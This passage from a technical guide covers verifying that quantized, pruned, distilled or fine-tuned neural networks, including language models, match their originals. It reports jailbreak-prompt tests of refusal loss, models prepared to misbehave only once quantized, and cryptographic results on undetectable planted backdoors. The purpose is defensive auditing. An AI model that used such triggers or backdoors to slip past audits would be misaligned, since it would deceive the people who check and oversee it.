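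A miter needs two models, and each five-gate full adder takes 17 clauses. Even the lower estimate gives about 7 trillion clauses for one token, or roughly 100 terabytes. Common SAT solvers number their variables with 32-bit integers, which only go up to about 4 billion, so they could not load the formula. A prompt of 100 tokens needs about 100 times as many gates, because the model processes every token.

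The table compares this with some of the largest checks so far. The weight counts for ReluDiff and SimCert are calculated from the networks' layer sizes.

| Check | Size | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness of binarized networks, with a SAT solver | 5 million clauses on average | Small changes to given images |
| Original and 16-bit versions, with ReluDiff | 4 million weights per network | Three pixels varying |
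| Original and pruned versions, with SimCert | 23 million weights | 30 pixels varying |
| Robustness of VGG16, in the VNN-COMP competition | 138 million weights | Changes to given images |
| Equivalence of two language models | 8 billion weights per model | All prompts of a given length |

The miter for a single token would have more than a million times as many clauses as the binarized networks. Merging could greatly shrink the miter if the edit changed only the last layer, but not if the edit quantized every weight.

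Bounding methods do not need gates, so the comparison is less discouraging for them. VGG16, an image classifier that joined the benchmarks of the annual VNN-COMP competition in 2022, applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so one image takes about 15 billion multiplications. That is roughly twice as many as one token takes in the language model. Verifiers could still prove some robustness claims about VGG16, because many of its neurons stay on or stay off across all the small image changes being checked. The amount of computation in a network is therefore not always the main obstacle.

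For language models, the input region is a bigger problem. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries about 17 bits, so a prompt of 100 tokens has about 1,700 free bits. If one token is free, an engineer can run all 128,000 prompts through both models in about two minutes at 1,000 prompts a second. If two tokens are free, there are 16 billion prompts, and the same test takes about six months.

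## Partial checks for large language models

A full equivalence proof is infeasible for a large language model because its miter would need trillions of clauses for a single token. Engineers can still check parts of the model or prove limited claims about it. These checks are worthwhile because an edit can weaken a model's safety behavior while its usual scores stay steady.

### How edits change safety behavior

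*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized versions of six models with their baselines. In nine versions, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points, while the quality score for ordinary answers changed by no more than 2 points. Seven of the nine used GPTQ or AWQ, two common methods for rounding weights to 4 bits. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar case for medical questions.

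Distillation can have the same effect. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues trained three small chat models to imitate larger ones on harmless instructions. Afterwards, all three complied with harmful requests more often on most benchmarks.

| Edit | Model | Usual score | Safety measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
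| GPTQ, 4 bits | Llama-3.2-1B | Text similarity up 8.5 points | Refusals down 68.2 points | Kadadekar |
| AWQ, 4 bits | Llama-3.2-3B | Text similarity down 0.8 points | Refusals down 22.7 points | Kadadekar |
| 4-bit integers | Qwen2.5-7B | Medical exam accuracy down 1.7% | Refusals down 17.8% | *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* |
| Distillation | Llama-3.2-3B | Instruction following up from 19.8 to 29.0 | Harmful compliance up from 12.2% to 39.8% | Budathoki and colleagues |

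Text similarity to a reference answer is a crude measure of quality, and rounding is unlikely to have made the smallest Llama model eight points better. The distillation figures compare the student with itself before distillation, not with its teacher. They also depend on the format of the training text. Harmful compliance in Qwen2.5-3B rose from 17.7% to 30.8% when the training examples included the usual chat markers, but only to 17.8% when they were plain text.

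Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data, can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests even if the data are harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, and some of its fine-tuned versions complied with more than 80%. Training on math problems mostly left refusals intact. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed harmful compliance by up to 26 percentage points, so each run has to be checked separately.

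Damage from pruning is usually easier to notice. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four small models. All four lost at least 93% of their original scores in math and in function calling (calling software tools correctly). Llama-3.2-1B lost two of its 16 layers, and its safety score fell from 0.83 to about 0.62. A model that refuses everything, or answers everything, would score 0.5. Pruning can also damage less visible abilities. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) set half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to zero. Classifiers that use the model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones then became less accurate.

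How well a pruned model refuses prompts depends on which parts the engineer prunes. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) pruned 30% of Llama-2-7B-Chat. With an ordinary method, the model failed to refuse 35% of the prompts it should have refused. Protecting the parts most involved in refusals reduced this to 22%.

Quantization can make a model less or more compliant with harmful requests. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave Llama-3.2-3B 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit version with 34.8%. But the 4-bit version complied with 13 prompts that the original had refused, so one-sided preservation failed even though the overall rate improved. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.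 In a different test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, and Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2% after quantization.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors moved the results by up to several points in either direction, but the average was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every rounding error reversed the estimated shift, so the direction of the change depends on the exact errors. A different 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model, so a result for one 4-bit version is weak evidence about another, even when both come from the same original model. Kaya also notes that someone can prepare a model to behave well at full precision and misbehave only once quantized.

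Quantization can also undo unlearning, an edit meant to remove knowledge such as how to make a biological weapon. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that quantization erases a change if the old and new weights round to the same value. With steps of 0.1, for example, 0.512 and 0.514 both become 0.5. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found in *Forgetting That Sticks* that typical unlearning methods change each weight by an amount 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between neighboring 4-bit values. They report that earlier work recovered up to 83% of the removed knowledge by quantizing the model.

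A small update can still change a weight near a rounding boundary by a full step. An update of a hundredth of a step does this to about one weight in 100. Some edits survive quantization better than others. *KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method whose effect largely persisted at both 8 and 4 bits. An engineer who quantizes an unlearned model should use the unlearned model as the reference, because agreement with the original would mean the knowledge had returned.

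### Exact equivalence of computation graphs

Engineers can prove exact equivalence when they change the program that runs a model but not its weights, for example by splitting the work across several chips or combining several operations into one. A computation graph describes such a program as a network of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers.

Suppose the original program computes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ on one chip. The new version computes a₁b₁ on one chip and a₂b₂ on another, then adds the results. A checker can prove the two equal with a rule that allows a sum of products to be computed in parts. If the new version leaves out the final addition, no valid rule can prove the outputs equal.

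*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a checker built on this principle. Scalify stores both graphs in an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions already known to be equal. Each rule adds equal expressions or merges groups, and the graphs are proved equivalent once their outputs are in the same group. This resembles SAT sweeping in that each proved match makes later ones easier.

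Scalify checked Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, within minutes on an ordinary machine. It works on whole tensors, so the number of weights in them hardly affects how long the check takes. It also reuses its result for layers with the same structure. The method is sound if its rules are sound, but it can fail to verify some correct programs. It caught 17 of 19 known bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software.

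*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver, rather than rewrite rules, to prove that a plan for training a model on many devices is mathematically equivalent to the model's specification. Zulkifli and colleagues report that this approach can take days on very large models.

The tool in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* creates new rules when its existing ones are not enough. It proves some of them with a solver, but when it cannot inspect the internals of an operation, it only tests the rule on random inputs. An "equivalent" verdict that relies on a rule that was only tested is strong test evidence, not a proof. The tool detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight others that developers later confirmed.

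The operations that such tools cannot analyze are often GPU kernels, small programs written to run fast on graphics processors. *Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) checks these kernels by running them on symbols instead of numbers. If one kernel computes (x + y)² and another computes x² + 2xy + y², an algebra program can subtract one expression from the other and confirm that the result is 0. Racer found 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels from widely used libraries. Vu and Tan estimate that even an ideal version of the usual test, which compares outputs on sample inputs, could have found only 47 of them.

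One of the bugs is in a normalization kernel that needs to recover the variance v from a stored value, 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The kernel adds ε instead of subtracting it, so the result is too large by 2ε. With ε = 0.00001, the error is 0.00002, which is smaller than the rounding differences that testers have to tolerate. Symbolic comparison finds the bug because it involves no rounding.

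A graph check can prove that two programs compute the same function in exact arithmetic, but this does not guarantee identical output. The programs may round differently on real hardware, and a tiny difference can change which token a model outputs. Graph checks also cannot prove that a quantized model matches its original, because the weights differ. They can confirm that a fast program for the quantized model computes the same function as a simple one using the same quantized weights.

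### Bounds on one layer or block

When the weights change, engineers can bound the error in one layer and then work out how it affects later layers. For example, a network might have two layers that each multiply their input by 1. If quantization changes those weights to 1.1 and 0.9, the output for an input of 1 changes from 1 to 0.99.

*When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) separates such an error by layer, using hybrid networks in which only the first few layers are quantized. Quantizing the first layer alone gives 1.1, a change of +0.10. Quantizing the second as well gives 0.99, a further change of −0.11. The two changes add up exactly to the total error of −0.01, but a worst-case bound must add their sizes, which gives 0.21, 21 times the actual error.

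In a deeper network, the errors compound from layer to layer, as they do in compact proofs. If eₗ is the error that layer l introduces and Lₗ is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference in its input, the total error in a network of n layers is at most

e₁L₂L₃…Lₙ + e₂L₃…Lₙ + … + eₙ

A transformer consists of blocks that each add their result to their input. If that result can change by up to half as much as the input does, the block can magnify a difference by a factor of up to 1.5. With 32 such blocks and an error of 0.001 in each, the bound on the output difference is about 863, which is too large to be useful.

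Attention steps are particularly sensitive. An attention step compares a query with the keys of earlier tokens and turns the resulting scores into weights for averaging the tokens' values. Suppose the query is 10, two keys are equal, and the tokens' values are 4 and −4. The weights are then 0.50 each, and the output is 0. If quantization raises the first key by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01, the scores change by 0.1 in opposite directions. The weights become 0.55 and 0.45, and the output rises to 0.40. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) derives general bounds for attention and for a transformer's other layers that hold if the values stay within a known range.

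Such bounds are valid but can be pessimistic on real data, as *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) notes. Tighter results for particular methods apply more narrowly. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) bounds the error of two rounding methods on the data used to set them up, but leaves transformer layers to future work.

Errors that cancel can also mislead the designers of quantization methods. QEP, for example, adjusts each layer to make up for errors in earlier ones. Its designers published a guarantee that this never makes the error bound worse, but *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) shows that the guarantee fails even for two layers with one weight each.

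In the network above, the method would lower the second weight from 1 to 0.909 to make up for the first weight of 1.1. If rounding then subtracts 0.1, as before, the second weight becomes 0.809 and the output is 0.89. The adjustment increases the error from 0.01 to 0.11 because the two original errors had almost canceled.

A proved layer bound guarantees that the layer's output changes by at most a stated amount when both versions receive the same input. Engineers can use it to decide which layers need more bits. It predicts refusals poorly, because Kaya's tests with shuffled errors showed that errors of the same size can increase or decrease refusals.

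### Bounded claims about prompts and answers

The simplest check of a whole language model covers a finite list of prompts. The engineer runs both models on them with greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, and compares the answers. If the answers match, the models are strictly equivalent on those prompts, at least on the hardware and software used.

Strict equivalence is usually too demanding a requirement. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit versions reproduced only 7% to 35% of the original models' answers word for word, although the rate of harmful answers did not change significantly. An engineer can instead check whether both models refuse, but this requires judging each answer. Kaya's automatic judge agreed with a human on 78% to 90% of answers, depending on the model.

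A claim can also cover a whole set of prompts and a fixed number of generated tokens. Chip designers handle circuits with memory by unrolling them, making one copy of the circuit for each clock cycle and connecting each copy's stored bits to the next copy. A language model can be unrolled the same way, with one copy per generated token, because each new token becomes part of the next input.

To check that two models choose the same first ten tokens, an engineer can compare one token at a time, because both models receive the same text at each step as long as they have agreed so far. To check only that both models refuse, the engineer has to track two separate texts, because the wording may differ from the first token onward.

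A check that covers only the start of an answer can miss the harmful part. When Kaya supplied a compliant opening, 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B answers reached the 128-token limit. Many of these started with something like a refusal and began to comply just before the cutoff. A proof about the first ten tokens would not have covered the compliant part.

*DiffRNN* (2020) combines unrolling with differential verification for recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state forward. It bounds the difference between the states of two similarly structured networks at each step. On average, its results were 2.73 times as accurate as those of POPQORN, a leading verifier for single recurrent networks, and it was 60% faster.

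For example, suppose the original network computes its next state as tanh(x + 0.9h), where x is the input and h is the current state, and the edited network uses 0.88 instead of 0.9. The tanh function returns values between −1 and 1 and never moves two numbers farther apart. The difference after each step is therefore at most 0.9 times the previous difference plus 0.02, so it never exceeds 0.2, however long the sequence. With factors of 1.1 and 1.08, the bound grows without limit. After 26 steps it exceeds 2, the largest difference tanh allows, so it is no longer useful.

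Differences build up less smoothly in a language model's text. A small change in the scores doesn't affect the text if the model still selects the same token, but if it selects another, the rest of the answer can be completely different.

A third option is to allow small changes to one prompt. A list of permitted changes is easier to interpret than a ball around the prompt's embeddings. If ten words in a prompt each have four acceptable synonyms, the prompt has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions. At 1,000 prompts a second, an engineer can compare the two models' next tokens on all of them in under three hours. The result is exact for those versions but does not cover a prompt with an eleventh word changed.

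### Exact checks of a small component

Some chatbots use a small safety classifier, which takes the language model's internal activations as input, to determine whether to block a request. If the classifier is a weighted sum with a threshold, an engineer can compare two versions of it exactly.

For example, suppose the original classifier computes 1.9x₁ − 0.8x₂, where both activations lie between 0 and 1, and blocks a request if the score is at least 1. Quantization changes the formula to 2x₁ − x₂. The new score minus the old one is 0.1x₁ − 0.2x₂, which is never less than −0.2. If the engineer lowers the threshold to 0.8, the new classifier will block everything the old one blocked, though it may also block more harmless requests. The calculation is just as simple with thousands of activations.

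This establishes one-sided preservation for the classifier only if both versions receive the same activations, so it does not cover an edit to the language model that produces them. To measure the effect of such an edit, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognize harmful requests from the original models' activations, then applied the classifiers unchanged to the activations of the fine-tuned versions.

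The classifier missed at most 3% of harmful requests when it read activations at the last token of the request. It missed a median of 39% in the models with weakened refusals when it read them at the last token before the answer begins. An engineer who plans to keep a classifier after fine-tuning should probably read the activations at the end of the request and test the classifier again on the fine-tuned model.

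A classifier that still works does not show that the model still refuses harmful requests, because the classifier identified these requests as harmful even in models that complied with most of them. Kadadekar likewise found that the activation direction associated with refusal stayed almost the same after quantization, even in models that then refused far less often.

### Statistical comparison of outputs

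Testing a random sample of prompts can put an upper bound on how often two models are likely to differ. If they differ on a share p of prompts, the chance that n random prompts reveal no difference is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to about 5% when n ≈ 3/p.

| Rate of differences to rule out | Matching samples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
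| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |

If one difference is found, the required number rises to about 4.7/p. The guarantee from a random sample doesn't cover prompts chosen by an attacker. Even in ordinary use, a rate of one in a million would mean ten differences a day for a service with ten million daily conversations.

Quantized models rarely produce such a clean sample. In Kaya's tests, even 8-bit versions changed the judged label on 3% to 10% of prompts. It is more useful to test whether the changes mostly go one way. On the 400 jailbreak prompts, 54 answers from Llama-3.2-3B changed from complying to not complying, and 13 changed in the opposite direction. If both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million tries.

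Finding no significant difference between two models does not show that they are equivalent. Kaya counts them as equivalent only if a 90% confidence interval for the change lies within 5 points of zero. When Kaya supplied a compliant opening, the interval for Llama-3.2-3B was −3.0 to +3.0 points using the automatic judge's labels, which meets this standard. Using the smaller set of human labels, the interval was −9.1 to +10.7 points, too wide to meet it.

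Customers who use a model over the internet may want to know whether the provider has replaced it with a cheaper version. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares text sampled from a trusted copy with text sampled from the provider. The test measures how much the two samples differ, then repeatedly mixes them, splits them at random, and measures the difference again. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the test reports that the models differ.

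The test is poor at detecting quantization. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. A 5% rate is no better than chance, because the test also flags identical models as different 5% of the time. Mixing a substitute model's answers with genuine ones can also hide the substitution.

More access to the trusted model allows other tests. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that takes a token from the provider's answer and ranks it among the tokens the trusted model would produce. If the models are the same, all ranks should be equally common. DiFR's own method compares models that use the same random seed, so matching models should make nearly the same random choices.

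### Comparing learned features

Engineers can also compare what two models represent internally by training a single crosscoder on both. A feature that helps describe only one model may point to a difference in behavior.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model and shares the rest. Comparing Qwen with Llama, it found a feature only in Qwen that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one only in Llama that controls claims of American exceptionalism. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses a crosscoder to predict the side effects of unlearning and fine-tuning. It trains the crosscoder on text unrelated to the edit, so the engineer does not have to guess which subjects the edit affected.

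Such comparisons produce both misses and false alarms. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to behave in a known way. Its new method found a relevant feature in all ten, but an earlier method found one in only six. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) notes that the usual way of deciding whether a feature belongs to only one model is noisy, and that many features flagged this way are shared by both models.

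Comparing two models' features cannot prove whether the models are equivalent, but it can help an engineer choose which prompts to test. The engineer can also artificially strengthen a suspicious feature and see whether the model's behavior changes.

### Differences that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who edits a model can plant a difference that is practically impossible to find. Their result has two versions, which differ in how much the auditor can see.

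In the black-box version, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. The altered model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input that makes the altered model misbehave. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), this version requires only that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist.

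In the white-box version, the auditor also sees every weight and the training data, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains. The original proof of this version applies only to networks with a single layer and weights drawn from a known random distribution, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). A later extension to language models relies on a form of program scrambling that is still impractical.

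These results rule out any efficient test that finds every planted difference from inputs and outputs alone, even with more samples or better-chosen prompts. Ordinary benchmarks can still detect accidental damage, and Kadadekar used them to measure large losses of refusals.

A sound equivalence checker may run out of time, but it will not certify two models as equivalent if they differ. An engineer who accepts only proved edits is therefore safe from a planted difference, but only for the inputs and the equivalence relation that the proof covers. No such proof is available for a quantized language model.

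An engineer who has the original model can avoid the search by repeating the quantization with trusted software and comparing the new file with the existing quantized one bit by bit. If the conversion always gives the same result, a match shows that nobody altered the model during or after quantization. It does not show that the quantized model is safe, because someone may have prepared the original to misbehave once quantized.

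## Judging whether a certificate can be trusted

A reviewer approving an edited network may receive little more than a claim, such as "top-1 equivalent on this region", and a log that ends in "unsatisfiable". A bug in a solver or conversion program can produce a false claim, and even a true one can guarantee almost nothing about the network in use.

### Checking an "unsatisfiable" answer

A reviewer can run the counterexample when a solver returns "satisfiable", but there is nothing to run when it returns "unsatisfiable", so modern SAT solvers can also write a proof. The proof is a list of new clauses, each of which must follow from the earlier ones. It ends with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. A program checks each clause by assuming it is false and working out what the earlier clauses then force. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause is valid.

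Two steps are enough for the pruned neuron's miter with x₃ fixed at 0. As before, the original neuron outputs f = v OR w and the edited one outputs g, where v and g are both x₁ AND x₂.

1. Add the clause (¬g). If g were 1, f would be 1 too, but the miter requires them to differ.
2. Add the empty clause. Since g is 0, f must be 1. Since x₃ is 0, w is 0 and v must be 1, so x₁ and x₂ are both 1. That makes g 1, a contradiction.

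Most solvers write proofs in the DRAT format, which doesn't list the earlier clauses that each step needs, so the checker has to search for them. The LRAT format lists them in order, so a checker does no searching and is simple enough that programmers can prove it correct. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) describes a two-stage method in which a fast unverified program adds the lists and a verified checker tests the result against the original formula. A bug in the first program cannot make the verified checker accept a false claim.

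*Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking a proof used to be slow, but with the solver CaDiCaL it can now take less time than solving. In *Happy Ending* (2024), a computer proof about points in the plane, CaDiCaL sent its proof to a verified checker while still solving, so nobody had to store the huge files. Some specialized solvers also produce proofs, including CryptoMiniSat-BNN, the solver for binarized networks.

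Unverified checkers have bugs of their own. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) used AI agents to write verified checkers and compared them with existing ones. One existing checker, lrat-check, accepted a proof that (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) has no solution, although the proof had no supporting clauses and x₂ = 1 satisfies the formula. Verification need not make a checker slow, since Philipp's LRAT checker was as fast on a single thread as the fastest unverified one, on proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes.

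Even a valid proof covers only the formula that the solver read. Philipp found that a new solver, Sundance, ignored commands to retract earlier assumptions. Suppose an engineer checks one region, retracts it and then checks a second region that does not overlap the first. No input satisfies both sets of assumptions, so a solver that keeps both will answer "unsatisfiable" even if the networks differ everywhere, and its proof would pass a verified checker.

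The program that turns the networks into a formula can also introduce errors. Philipp planted 18 faults in one such conversion program, and the existing tests failed to detect 15 of them. One fault swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", which would change when a neuron fires. A reviewer can run the same kind of test by changing a weight so that the two networks disagree on a known input in the region. If the check still passes, it contains an error.

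### Proofs from neural network verifiers

Verifiers for real-valued networks have bugs too, but few of them produce proofs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests them on networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks do not find. It revealed bugs in three well-established tools: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the verifier Marabou that produces proofs. Each proof is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases. For every final case, the tree stores a list of multipliers, called a Farkas vector, that combines the case's equations into an obvious contradiction.

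For example, take the networks a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(0.9x) again, with x between −1 and 1. The claim is that d = a − b is always less than 0.2. The verifier splits on whether x is positive. If it is, a = x and b = 0.9x. Multiplying the equations for a, b and d by 1, −1 and 1 and adding them gives d = 0.1x, which is at most 0.1, so d cannot reach 0.2. If x is negative or zero, a and b are both 0, so d is 0. The checker only has to repeat this arithmetic and confirm that the two cases cover the whole input range.

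Real proofs are much longer because the verifier also stores a proof for every tighter bound it derives, even those it never uses. Isac and colleagues trace which bounds each contradiction depends on and delete the rest. The table gives averages for three of their six benchmarks, with proof size measured as the number of Farkas vectors.

| Benchmark | Proof size | Verification time | Checking time |
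|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 s → 288 s | 66 s → 8 s |
| MNIST digits (CORA) | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 s → 1,406 s | 1,633 s → 365 s |
| Sentence classifiers (SafeNLP) | 55,067 → 10,063 | 14.7 s → 15.9 s | 5.9 s → 1.0 s |

Across all six benchmarks, the method shrank proofs by 37% to 82% and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. Verification took 7% to 20% longer on five of them and slightly less time on the sixth. The memory saving may matter more. Deletion reduced the number of collision-avoidance queries that exceeded the 16-gigabyte limit from 57 to 20 out of 180, though another 20 reached the five-hour time limit with deletion.

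One collision-avoidance query either ran out of memory or produced a proof that failed the check. Isac and colleagues suspect that rounding errors made the verifier unstable on that query. Rounding can also affect the checker, so *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker that uses exact arithmetic and has a formally verified core.

An engineer could get a proof of ε-equivalence by giving this version of Marabou a product network. This would work only for small networks, since even the ordinary version certified very few MNIST claims in the VeryDiff experiments. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) suggests reducing the computation by proving the property on a smaller, simplified network, then proving that the simplified network covers everything the full one can do.

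### Real arithmetic and the arithmetic of the hardware

A correct proof about real numbers may not hold on a computer that rounds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once.

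In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found verified image classifiers that fail for this reason. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier MIPVerify could only just certify the region around it. They then found images inside that region that the network misclassified when run in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Different implementations of the same network made different rounding errors, so they had to search separately for each one.

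Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the arithmetic they run on. One classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier they tested missed some of these altered networks. An ordinary quantization or pruning step is unlikely to create such a network by accident, but a reviewer who receives a network from an untrusted supplier can't rule one out.

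For ordinary edits, a margin can cover the rounding error. Suppose a verifier proves that two networks differ by at most 0.048 in real arithmetic, and that rounding changes each network's output by at most 0.0005. The computed outputs then differ by at most 0.049, so the claim holds for ε = 0.05.

The rounding bound has to hold for every order of addition the hardware might use. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 10, a standard bound on the error of a 32-bit sum is about 0.0006 in any order. For a 16-bit sum, the bound is about 5, which is too large to be useful. Later layers can magnify rounding error, so the verifier has to include it at each layer, as QEBVerif does for quantization error. Some fast convolution methods rearrange the calculation itself and need a separate bound.

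Engineers can also fix the order of addition. *TAO* (2025) describes tools that recover the order a system uses and others that make results exactly repeatable, though the latter are considerably slower and take considerable engineering work. Szász and colleagues note that bounds computed in the same order and precision as the deployed network are sound for that network. Integer networks avoid most of the problem, because integer sums do not depend on the order unless they overflow, but if the original network uses floating point, it still needs its own rounding bound.

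Another option is to verify the program code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests eight software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 small C programs with known answers. The programs range from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. One checks SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, its output falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

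Each tool had 15 minutes per program. A false alarm means the tool reported a fault that does not exist, and a false proof means it declared a faulty program safe.

| Tool | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
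| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools were right on 11% of programs and wrong on 3%. They solved 42% of the programs with a single layer, but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. Manino and colleagues also cite earlier work in which software verifiers could not prove two matrix multiplication programs equivalent beyond a size of 10 × 10 × 10. Checking a whole pair of networks this way is therefore not yet feasible.

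A tool's version also matters. On the same benchmark, the 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers, mostly because of one faulty algorithm. The 2024 version gave none, and the 2025 version gave ten.

### Claims that cover almost nothing

Some proofs are correct but cover too few inputs to be useful. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark that tests whether an indoor robot still recognizes an object after its camera moves by up to a hundredth of a millimeter. Another benchmark tests whether a controller's safety certificate holds in every state the system can be in. Tools can report both results as "verified", so the reviewer has to check which inputs each proof covers.

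A high confidence threshold limits which inputs a proof covers, as a small region does. In the VeryDiff tests, some guarantees held only at a confidence of 0.9999999 or higher. Counting the realistic inputs that fall inside the region and meet the threshold reveals either problem. If 3 of 10,000 do, the proof covers about 0.03% of normal use.

A region can be empty. If an engineer mistakenly requires a sensor reading to be both above 5 and below 4, no counterexample exists and any two networks pass. Running the solver on the region's constraints alone reveals this, because it finds no input that satisfies them. An engineer can also load the same file twice by mistake and prove only that the original network equals itself. Philipp found that automated quality checks had accepted a test in which a program compared a file with itself.

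### Timeouts reported as passes

A script that looks only for counterexamples will count a check as a pass if it ended without an answer. The wording of log files makes such checks easy to miss. In Manino and colleagues' tests, CBMC returned an error code when it ran out of time, so a search for "timeout" would have found nothing. In Philipp's project, one script twice recorded success for a rejected proof because it read the exit status of the wrong program. Another script compared no files because the file names were wrong.

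Percentages can also mislead when they leave out unanswered claims. On the pruned MNIST networks, VeryDiff certified 85% of the claims it settled, but only 50% of all claims. The competition gives no points for a timeout, and a reviewer should not give credit for one either. If a tool splits a region into 1,000 parts and proves the claim for 999 of them, it has not proved the claim for the whole region, because the last part may contain a counterexample.

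### Sorting counterexamples

A reviewer should first run any counterexample through both networks, using the same hardware, software and batch size as in deployment, and ignore any outputs the verifier recorded. The competition's organizers did this after some recorded outputs did not match the networks' real ones.

Replaying a counterexample does not always settle whether it is valid. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they required an exact violation, they counted 62 wrong or unsupported answers. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, they counted 495, of which 437 came from one tool. When Manino and colleagues translated competition networks into C, the known counterexamples for 2 of 208 false properties no longer worked.

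| Result of the replay | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The networks agree everywhere they are run | Loose bounds, rounding, or an encoding error such as the treatment of ties | Correct or refine the check and run it again |
| They differ on some machines only | The outputs are very close to the limit | Reject the edit for those machines, or prove the claim with a margin |
| They differ, but the input cannot occur | The region is too large | Add a constraint and run the check again |
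| They differ where the edit was meant to change the output | The relation is too strict | Exclude those inputs and check the new behavior separately |
| They differ, and the edited network is wrong | The edit caused damage | Reject the edit |
| They differ, and the original is wrong | The edit corrected a fault | Accept the change only after a separate check of the new behavior |

The third row is the easiest to misuse. A physical limit, such as a car's top speed, is a good reason to exclude inputs that exceed it. Looking unlike the test set is a poor reason to exclude an image, because an attacker can supply unusual images.

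### Faults in the original network

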